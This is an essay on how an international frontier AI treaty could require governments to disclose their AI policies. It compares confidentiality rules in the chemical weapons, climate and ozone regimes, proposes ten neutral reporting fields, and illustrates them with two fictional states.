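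OPCW staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a member state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its confidential information. The organisation also grades information by sensitivity, based mainly on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else (*Confidentiality Supplement*, 2008).

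Governments can apply such tests to single answers rather than whole documents. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 718*, part of the US regulations for the treaty, lists which fields of each declaration form contain confidential business information. The list includes only one question on a form for factories that use certain chemicals, and every field on some other forms. It covers trade secrets rather than military ones, but a government could treat military secrets the same way.

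The Council of Europe's AI convention requires much less disclosure. It excludes matters of national defence, and Parties report only on what they do to apply it. A government therefore need not disclose that its intelligence service uses a frontier model, or even that its report leaves something out.

The Paris rules let each Party decide what is confidential, but they limit how much it can hide from expert reviewers. According to the UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling*, a Party that merges figures to protect military or business information must still give the reviewers its methods, assumptions and sources. It does not have to share the confidential data. If it chooses to do so during a country visit, the reviewers can read the data under supervision on the Party's premises but may not include them in their report.

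### Military emissions, counted but hard to find

Military emissions show how a secrecy provision works in practice. The IPCC's *Reporting Guidance* puts all of a country's military fuel use, from warships to barracks heating, in a category called "Non-specified". Countries leave emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of their national totals and report them separately as a note. The GHG Institute's *Confidentiality Issues*, training material for inventory reviewers, says that Parties often raise confidentiality concerns about these operations.

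Researchers often describe military reporting as voluntary. The Military Emissions Gap, a project that tracks what armed forces report, says the Kyoto Protocol excluded military emissions under pressure from the United States and the Paris Agreement made reporting them voluntary. The transparency guidelines are somewhat stricter. Each Party "shall report" estimates for all categories in its inventory, with no exception for armed forces, but it may merge figures into larger totals as far as necessary to protect military information. Only reporting a separate military figure is voluntary, but outsiders need that figure to judge a military's emissions.

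Alexander's *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse* looks at what the three largest military spenders had filed by 2025.

| Country | Military spending in 2023 | Latest military entry |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $916 billion | No inventory filed in 2025 |
| China | $297 billion | "Not occurring", for 2021 |
| Russia | $109 billion | 42 million tonnes for fixed sources in 2023, mixed with other government agencies; no figure for vehicles, ships and aircraft |

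Taken literally, China's entry would mean that the world's second-largest military spender had no such emissions. China probably counted them elsewhere in its inventory, in which case it should have used the code for "included elsewhere". If they were secret, it could have used "C", for confidential. Because it used neither code, readers cannot tell whether China counted this fuel at all.

Russia did report figures, but they are hard to interpret. The total fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then rose to 42 million in 2023. The army can hardly have burned less fuel in the first year of the war. Alexander suggests that emissions from civilian sources in the same category may have fallen, that Russia may have moved some emissions to another category, or that it reported selectively. The 2023 figure comes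 from a later filing than the others, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

Secrecy explains only some of the gaps in military emissions reporting. The US Department of Defense published its own emissions inventory in 2024, so the United States evidently did not consider a total too sensitive to release. According to the Military Emissions Gap, a project by the research charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), only a few countries withhold data on national security grounds. Many others either do not separate military emissions or combine them with civilian ones, such as those from search and rescue. Of the 20 largest military spenders in 2021, only Germany reported its military fuel emissions in line with the basic requirements, according to CEOBS's *A framework for military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*.

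Armed forces are usually estimated to cause 5.5 per cent of global emissions. If they were a country, they would have the fourth-largest carbon footprint, according to CEOBS's *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025). Crawford (2026), in *How much does war contribute to the climate crisis?*, says in effect that the total is unknown, because there is no comprehensive accounting of emissions from militaries, arms industries or war. The 5.5 per cent also does not measure how many tonnes are missing from national inventories. A footprint normally includes supply chains, which account for most of the emissions of the British and EU militaries, and governments already count emissions from domestic tank factories under industry. Some of the apparently missing emissions are therefore reported under other categories, though nobody can say how much.

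The rules on merging figures made it easier for governments to avoid showing their armed forces' figures separately without claiming that they were secret. When a Party merges certain rows in the tables on oil and gas leaks or carbon dioxide storage, it must explain why in a box below the table. The UNFCCC procedures include no equivalent duty for the table that contains military fuel, although a Party must still explain its methods to reviewers.

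### Five ways to report on the protection of model weights

A frontier AI treaty could ask each government how well its developers protect model weights from theft. Suppose a state has four frontier developers, and its security agency stages three mock attacks on each to try to copy the weights. Two developers withstand every attack, one withstands two, and the last withstands one. The agency also finds two weaknesses that the attackers used. The table lists what the government could publish, with the least demanding method first.

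| Method | What the state could publish | What the public still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Omit and say so | "We test how well developers protect model weights. We withhold the results for reasons of national security." | Whether the defences work |
| Aggregate | "In 12 mock attacks on four developers, the attackers copied the weights three times." | Whether the failures occurred at one developer or several |
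| Give a range | "Each developer withstood between one and three of its three attacks." | Which developer is the weakest |
| File a confidential annex | "We have given the treaty secretariat each developer's results and a list of the weaknesses we found." | The results themselves |
| Have a trusted reviewer attest | "Experts from two foreign AI institutes read the full results. They confirm that our summary is accurate and that the developers have repaired both weaknesses." | The details behind the reviewers' judgement |

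A national total conceals a company's results only if the country has several frontier developers, because with one developer the total is that company's result. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, avoids this problem by combining figures across countries. Under UNEP's *Decision I/11*, each Party reports its production and trade in each controlled substance, and the secretariat combines several Parties' figures so that readers cannot work out any confidential one. An AI secretariat could publish combined results in the same way. Readers would know how often mock attacks succeeded across, say, six countries, but they could not use the result to press any one government to do better.

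The range of results across developers can reveal more than the total. A total of three successful attacks doesn't show that a developer failed two of its three tests, but the range does. Governments could misuse ranges by choosing one so wide that it is always true, such as "between none and three". A treaty could prevent this by fixing the allowed ranges in advance.

A confidential annex gives other governments the detail, but an office holding every country's list of weaknesses would attract the same thieves that developers are trying to keep out. The chemical weapons rules reduce this danger by allowing the organisation to ask only for the minimum information it needs. Sensitive plans and photographs that inspectors need for a single factory may stay locked up there. A state reporting on model weights could likewise submit its scores and keep the description of each weakness at home.

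Foreign reviewers could then read those descriptions without taking them away, as climate reviewers may during a country visit. Scholefield and colleagues propose much stronger oversight for AI, with a network of national AI safety institutes that would oversee audits of developers' information security and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A reviewer who only confirms a government's statement would need far less power, but the government would still have to let foreigners see its developers' failures. It would probably accept reviewers only from close allies, and their confirmation would reassure its rivals less.

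Governments can combine these methods. For this item, outsiders would probably learn the most, at an acceptable risk, from a total confirmed by reviewers, because it would be hard to falsify and of little use to a thief. Details of a weakness are most useful to an attacker before the developer has repaired it, so a treaty could let a government withhold them in one report and require a summary in the next. Under the climate rules, by contrast, information that a Party marks as confidential during a review has no automatic release date, and even after 20 years the secretariat would ask for the Party's consent to release it.

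### Does an exemption that states judge for themselves empty the rule?

Critics of such clauses can point to *GATT Article XXI Security Exceptions*, the world trade rule under which no government has to furnish information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Those two words leave the judgement to the government. If an AI treaty used the same wording, a government could invoke it for every item on the list, file a report with no content and still comply.

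One reply is that governments would at least have to state which items they were withholding. If nine of ten states publish the results of their mock attacks and the tenth withholds them, its neighbours, parliament and press know what to ask about. The military figures give this reply some support. Alexander's team could compare the 60 largest military spenders because the inventory tables have a place for military emissions, which makes missing or implausible entries easy to see. Such omissions would be much harder to detect in a free-form report.

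But China's "not occurring" also shows how such a statement can fail. A declared gap is informative only if the government has to distinguish "we have nothing to report" from "we will not tell you". An AI treaty would need separate codes for the two and a rule that governments say when they have merged a secret item with others. It would also help if reviewers could ask about an implausible code. Under the Paris rules, a Party that marks information as confidential during a review "should" give its basis, for instance the law that protects it. The treaty could make this compulsory and apply it to every withheld item.

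A truthful statement that a state has withheld information on security grounds has limited value. States with excellent defences and states with poor ones both have reasons to hide them, so readers should not treat silence as an admission of weakness. If every state withholds the same item, readers can learn little about any one state by comparing it with the others.

Sometimes the existence of information is itself secret. A government that wrote "withheld: tests of our military's own model" would confirm that its military had one. To avoid this, governments would probably all enter the same phrase whether or not they had anything to hide, and readers would learn nothing from it. Drafters would do better to leave such items off the list of required disclosures.

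The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids much of the problem because members cannot use secrecy to avoid showing that they comply. But that treaty bans a type of weapon and has inspectors to check the ban. An AI treaty that only required governments to publish their policies would have neither a ban nor inspectors, and governments would have less reason to open secret files to one another.

The national security objection holds for individual figures, since no treaty is likely to force a government to publish a result it considers dangerous. It is weaker against the rule as a whole if governments must claim secrecy item by item. If a state withheld two of ten items in one report and seven in the next, the change would be visible, and other governments could ask for the reason. The UNFCCC secretariat already keeps a register that records, for each review, the Party, the subject and the type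 of information the Party marked as confidential. An AI treaty could require its secretariat to publish a similar register without disclosing the confidential information itself.

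## Information a treaty could require in national frontier AI policies

### Proposals for an AI treaty

Proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI differ mainly in how much each government would decide for itself. Some would have governments make their own commitments and answer to one another for them, as under the Paris Agreement. Others would set limits on AI training that apply to everyone.

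*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) uses the climate treaty as a model because differing national interests may put a binding global treaty out of reach. It proposes voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, introduced in phases and with easier terms for developing countries. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argues that such an agreement should include common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, protection of model weights and independent testing of risky systems. Despite the article's title, most of these are rules of conduct. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

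The proposal closest to a minimum-content rule is *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. It proposes a UN roadmap with six annexes, one of which would define a "minimum global baseline for documentation" covering how countries classify risks and what they disclose. That annex would also help countries recognise one another's rules. Countries would keep their own regulations, because "interoperability does not require uniformity". The UN's Global Dialogue cannot negotiate treaties, so the finished roadmap would go to the General Assembly.

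Others favour a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid, with specific duties where states already agree and vague ones elsewhere. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, add a safety protocol with four tiers of risk. Governments could regulate the lowest tier as they wished and would license the second under common standards. Only an international laboratory could develop models in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until adequate safety measures existed.

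Supporters of binding limits go further. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft treaty text with two thresholds for training computation, which a yearly conference in Geneva could adjust. States could add stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft text for governments that want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans.

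On this view, information requirements are too weak, because a government could perfectly describe a policy that lets a dangerous training run go ahead. The risk also differs from climate change. Other countries can partly offset the emissions that one country's weak climate pledge allows, but if a single training run produced a model that nobody could control, restraint elsewhere would not undo the damage.

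A treaty could start by requiring information because states are more likely to accept that than binding limits. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect formal treaties to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Binding limits also fail if important states stay out. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn From Climate Change*, the United States' failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol "essentially scuttled" the protocol's aims.

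A state could support both, since negotiators would need to know which models each country covers and how it counts computation before they could agree on a limit. The disagreement is about timing. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think dangerous systems could appear within a few years, but climate negotiators took far longer to move from general duties to specific ones. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after.

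None of these proposals seems to list each item a government's own policy document must contain. The test, the ten fields and the two fictional states below are new, but adapted from the climate, energy and nuclear rules. No government has proposed or tried them.

### A test for a neutral field

A field is one item on the list of required information. A field collects information without dictating policy if every government can answer it truthfully, including a government with no rule. A drafter can test a field by writing the answer that the least regulated state would give. If that state would have to change its policy, leave the field blank or answer falsely, the field dictates policy.

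| Wording that dictates | Neutral wording | What is wrong with the first wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop training at this threshold." | "State the threshold at which training must stop, or that there is none." | A state without a threshold has to adopt one |
| "Describe how your regulator approves training runs." | "State whether developers need approval before training, and from whom." | It assumes a regulator and an approval process |
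| "Explain how you keep model weights safe from foreign spies." | "State what protection developers must give model weights, or that there is no requirement." | It assumes that the weights are safe |
| "If you have no rule on reporting incidents, explain why." | "State your rule on reporting incidents, or that there is none, and your reasons." | Only states without a rule have to defend themselves |

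A good field must be worded neutrally and also produce different answers from states with different policies. "Describe your approach to AI safety" is neutral but nearly useless, because a state with a licensing regime and a state with no rules could both reply that they take a balanced, risk-based approach.

Critics could still object that the list indirectly imposes substantive requirements. A government that has to write "none" under thresholds, security and incidents will look careless, and may adopt rules just to avoid that. Supporters of the Paris model want this pressure. But a government that wrote "none" would still comply with the treaty. The pressure comes from readers, who may equally conclude that "none" is sensible for a country with no large developer.

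The choice of subjects is harder to defend as neutral. A list only of risks suggests that a good policy mainly restricts developers. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), by a group that includes Chinese researchers and companies, gives equal access to AI its own chapter alongside safety. Many developing countries would probably want equal access on the list too. Drafters could let governments add any other information, as the climate rules do, but the required fields would still shape what readers compare.

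Courts could also read substantive obligations into a duty to inform, as the International Court of Justice did with climate pledges. An AI treaty meant to be neutral on substance would need a clause stating that a duty to describe a rule does not imply a duty to have one. Supporters of binding limits would have reason to oppose that clause.

### Ten candidate fields

The right-hand column applies the test by giving the answer of a state that has developers but no rules.

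| Field | Possible wording | Answer from a state with no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | State which developers and models the policy covers, including training abroad, and what it excludes and why. | "It covers none. We consider existing law sufficient." |
| 2. Legal force | State whether each rule is law, contract or voluntary promise. Name the responsible body, its staff numbers and its powers. | "There are no rules and no responsible body." |
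| 3. Risks and methods | List the risks that anyone assesses under the policy, who assesses them and by what method. | "The policy requires no assessment." |
| 4. Thresholds and responses | For each risk, state the result at which a developer must stop training, delay release or add safeguards, who decides, and any conditions. | "There are no thresholds." |
| 5. Security | State what protection developers must give model weights and how you check it. | "There is no requirement." |
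| 6. Incidents | State what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and by when, and whether you would tell other governments. | "Nobody has to report. We have not decided whether we would tell others." |
| 7. State and military development | State whether the policy applies to models that the government or armed forces develop, or that others develop for them. | "It does not apply to them." |
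| 8. Time frame and indicators | Give the policy's start, end and review dates, and any indicator of progress with its starting value. | "There are no dates or indicators." |
| 9. Adequacy | State whether you consider the policy adequate and why, and what would follow if every state with a frontier developer did the same. | "We have not assessed this." |
| 10. Changes | List every change since the last version, including changes to definitions and methods. | "No changes." |

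A treaty could first require each national policy to state which developers and models it covers, because the rest of the policy applies only to them. Governments and researchers do not agree on which models count. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals whose lowest thresholds for regulation run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training computation, a ten-thousandfold range. The treaty could also ask governments to explain exclusions, as the climate accounting guidance already does when a Party leaves out a source of emissions. Governments may resist because a request for reasons can feel like a demand to include everything, but "these models are too small to do serious harm" would be a sufficient answer.

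The field on legal force would show whether a commitment is set in statute or only announced in a press release. Staff numbers matter because a law can give an agency the power to stop a training run without giving it staff who can judge when to use that power. Federal countries might find the legal force field awkward. The US government, for instance, would have to list California's and New York's laws alongside the voluntary White House accord, even if it opposed the state laws.

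To report on risks and methods, governments would describe the tests used, without having to adopt a common one, and give results under the main alternative scoring methods. Readers also need to know what a result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Developers will probably object that detailed methods reveal commercial secrets. Governments that depend on companies' own tests may also prefer not to disclose this.

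Thresholds are the most useful field for other governments and probably the hardest to negotiate. If tests showed that a model could help terrorists, neighbouring states would want to know whether the model's home government would halt training, delay release or do nothing. A government may fear that a published threshold will be treated as a promise, or will reveal to rivals when it plans to slow down. It could therefore attach conditions, such as "we will stop if other states with frontier developers stop". The wording covers such conditions, which the climate list omits.

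Governments would describe their security standard and how they check compliance, but not the weaknesses they found. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that states approve frontier training runs in advance, and divides protection into cybersecurity, physical security and personnel security. A government could report on each separately, since strong encryption is little help against an employee who takes a bribe. Security agencies may resist even this, and they could withhold individual answers if they disclosed that they were doing so.

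The incident field would give foreign governments something to rely on in an emergency, including a definition of an incident, which the US-China channel may lack. Officials may resist promising to notify other governments of incidents, because an early warning can expose a domestic company to lawsuits or reveal how an intelligence agency learned of a theft. They could answer that they would decide case by case, and other governments would then know not to count on a warning.

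Military powers will probably try to strike out the seventh field. But it covers only the reach of the policy, so a state can answer truthfully without revealing whether its armed forces have their own model. Many governments would presumably write that the policy does not apply to their armed forces. This would reveal no more than the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention does, but it would stop readers from assuming that a national licensing system covers everyone.

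Governments would choose their own indicators, and the choice is difficult. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that, among the conditions under which states might relax a limit on AI training, those that capture the real risk are generally harder to verify. Indicators have the same problem. Anyone can count security audits, but nobody can reliably measure the chance that a thief could copy the weights, which is the risk that matters. Governments may also dislike being judged by a number that a company can affect more than they can.

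The adequacy field is the one governments are most likely to fill with boilerplate, as they did with the fairness statements in climate pledges. The question about every other state doing the same is meant to make that harder. A government that calls its policy adequate because its developers are careful would have to consider what would happen if all governments relied on careful developers. Lawyers may advise ministers to say as little as possible, since courts have already examined whether national climate targets are fair.

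Governments have little reason to refuse to list changes to their policies, because anyone can compare the old and new public versions. A list would still help, because comparing them takes time and a reader may miss a new definition deep in the document.

### Two states complete the template

Arland and Belmar are fictional states, each with several frontier developers. Arland licenses large training runs, much as Belfield proposes, while Belmar relies on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. The table summarizes their second annual filings.

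| Field | Arland | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training runs in Arland above 10²⁶ operations. Excludes smaller runs, as too many to check, and runs abroad, as outside its jurisdiction. | Three companies with published frameworks, wherever they train. Excludes two newer developers, which have not volunteered. |
| Legal force | Law. An agency with 60 staff can refuse or stop a run. | Voluntary. A ministry team of four collects the frameworks and has no powers. |
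| Risks and methods | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, tested by the agency. | Each company chooses. All three test for weapons and cyberattacks, and one for loss of control. |
| Thresholds and responses | The agency stops a run if the model crosses its limits on weapons or cyberattacks. No limit for loss of control. | None set by the state. Two companies say they would stop training at their own thresholds, and one would delay release. |
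| Security | A national standard, with yearly audits. | No requirement. Companies describe their own measures. |
| Incidents | Deaths, serious injuries and stolen weights, to the agency within 72 hours. No plan to tell other governments. | No duty. Companies have agreed to tell the ministry, without a deadline. The ministry would warn affected governments. |
| State and military development | Civilian agencies need a licence. The armed forces do not. | The policy does not apply. |
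| Time frame and indicators | Three years. Indicator: share of licensed developers that passed a security audit, starting at 50 per cent. | No end date; review in two years. Indicator: share of released models above 10²⁵ operations that outsiders had tested, starting at 75 per cent. |
| Adequacy | Adequate, because no run above the threshold starts unchecked. If all states did the same, no large run would. | Adequate, because companies know their models best. Has not assessed what would follow if all states did the same. |
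| Changes | Raised the licensing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. | One company weakened its promise from stopping training to delaying release. |

Arland is stricter in most respects, but a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations could get more attention in Belmar, where the rules are voluntary. A year earlier, a company planning that run would have needed a licence in Arland. Now it needs none, and the agency may never hear of the run. In Belmar, the company's own framework would apply if it was one of the three that had published one. Readers can work this out from the first and last rows.

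Comparing the two filings also reveals a gap that neither government would notice from its own document. If the agency refused an Arland company a licence, the company could train the same model in a Belmar data centre, because Arland's law does not cover training runs abroad and Belmar has no rule to stop it. Arland's legislators can then see that they should either extend the law to Arland companies abroad or talk to Belmar.

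Which country gives the better answer on incidents depends on who is reading. Arland's regulator would learn of stolen weights within three days, but a neighbouring government might never hear. Belmar's ministry might learn late, or not at all, but has said it would pass the warning on. A third country worried about attacks with stolen models could use these answers to ask Arland to promise to notify it and Belmar to set a reporting deadline.

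Readers still could not tell which country was safer. Arland's agency may run its tests badly, and Belmar's companies may be more careful than they have promised to be. But a foreign regulator could now ask Arland why its agency tests for loss of control but has no limit for it.

### Empty answers and borrowed legitimacy

Belmar could also have written that "companies assess relevant risks using appropriate methods", which would be true but would tell readers almost nothing. Governments answer this vaguely when a form accepts general phrases, so the fields would work better with sub-items for names, dates and numbers, and separate codes for "none", "not assessed" and "withheld". Written questions from other governments, as under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, could expose some of the remaining vagueness, but not all of it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*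 suggests that states may hesitate to punish others for missing their climate commitments for fear of drawing attention to their own failures, and they may hesitate over AI for the same reason.

A complete filing could also lend credibility to a weak policy. Belmar's ministers might tell parliament that their policy "meets international requirements", when the treaty only required them to describe it. Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments treat a framework convention's minimum duties as all they need to do, and delay urgent action once they have met them. To make such claims harder to defend, the secretariat could state on every filing that registration is not approval, and publish a yearly table of the fields in which each state answered "none". GPPi (2026), a German think tank, wants reporting under the Council of Europe's AI convention to come with credible ways of verifying compliance.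 Verification would also help check whether Belmar's answers were true, but an accurately described policy could still be weak.

An information treaty could still delay talks on limits, because ministers who had just negotiated it might feel that they had dealt with frontier AI. Supporters of limits could reasonably insist on a fixed date for starting those talks in exchange for accepting the weaker treaty first.

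### A rule against quietly changing indicators

Belmar's indicator is the share of released models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations that outsiders had tested before release. It starts at six of eight, or 75 per cent. Two years later, officials decide that 10²⁵ operations no longer marks a frontier model and raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

| Models counted | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
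| Above 10²⁵ operations | 6 of 8 tested (75%) | 6 of 12 tested (50%) |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 2 of 2 tested (100%) | 4 of 5 tested (80%) |

Belmar's share fell from 75 to 50 per cent on the old definition and from 100 to 80 per cent on the new one. If Belmar simply replaced the old figure with the new one, readers would see a rise from 75 to 80 per cent. Brazil's base-year revision hid a weaker pledge in much the same way.

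A treaty could let governments change an indicator at any time if they explain the change, recalculate the starting value and report both versions for at least one more filing. It should not forbid changes, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given model, and a fixed computation threshold would gradually stop identifying the models that matter. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers Heim and Koessler want governments to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

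If a government could not report the old version because the test behind it no longer worked, for example because models had become too capable for it, the government would report the last reliable value and its date. The treaty should state the duty with "shall" rather than "should", which weakens some of the consistency rules in the climate guidance.

### Keeping the list up to date

Fast AI progress could make any list of required fields outdated. States can reduce this problem by keeping the list out of the treaty and letting a conference of the Parties adopt it, as they did at Katowice. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence draws a similar lesson from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which each country settled the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. However, the ten years between Katowice and the end of the first review would be far too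 long for AI. An AI conference could meet every year, as Miotti and Wasil propose for their thresholds. To avoid a deadlock like the one in the talks on "features" of climate pledges, its members could agree in advance that a change takes effect unless a set number of them object.

Neutral fields should stay useful longer than limits. If a treaty prohibited training above a fixed amount of computation, the limit could become obsolete as developers gained more from methods applied after the main training run, and researchers already disagree about whether to count that computation. If the treaty instead required each government to report "the threshold and the unit you measure it in", a government could switch to another measure without amending the treaty. However, two governments might then use units that readers cannot convert between.

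Governments' answers would go out of date faster than the treaty's questions. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a state could go from having no site for frontier training to having one well within a year. A five-year cycle like the one for climate pledges would be too slow to catch this. Governments could file every year and report within 30 days any change to a threshold, a rule's legal force or the policy's coverage.

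### Lighter duties for states without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to describe. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. Their officials would have to write "not applicable" in much of a full filing, and a treaty that required one might lose members for no benefit.

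A treaty could require only four fields from states without a frontier developer. They would confirm that they have no such developer, name a responsible body with a contact, describe their arrangements for incidents and list any changes. The incident field is worth keeping because AI models can cause harm in countries that have never trained one, for example through a cyberattack on a hospital.

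The Paris rules let countries decide for themselves whether they need lighter duties. This works tolerably when the issue is how many gases a country reports, but in an AI treaty it would let the few states that matter most excuse themselves, so the treaty would need an outside criterion. A state would count as a frontier state if, in the past three years, a company based there had trained a model above a threshold set by the conference, or if any part of such a training run had taken place on its territory. The secretariat would publish the list each year. A frontier state could not claim the lighter duties, however poor it was, but it could still ask for technical help.

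Covering training on a country's territory would bring in countries that host a foreign company's data centre but have no developer of their own. Such a country would probably object, but its officials control the site and may be the only ones with the legal power to enter it or cut off its electricity. Counting any part of a run also stops a company from dividing its training among four countries so that none of them qualifies. The secretariat would have to rely mostly on public information, so it would miss a secret military run.

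The conference would need to adjust the threshold every year. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁵ operations while computing became cheaper, the list would slowly fill with countries that had only ordinary models. If the conference raised it too quickly, as Arland did with its licences, a state with a risky model could drop off the list.

A state that newly crosses the line would also need a deadline for filing its first full policy. If it had a year, a company could build a data centre there, train a model and release it before any other government had read the rules that applied. The state should therefore have to file before the first large training run begins, which it could do in a few days if the truthful answer to most fields was "none".
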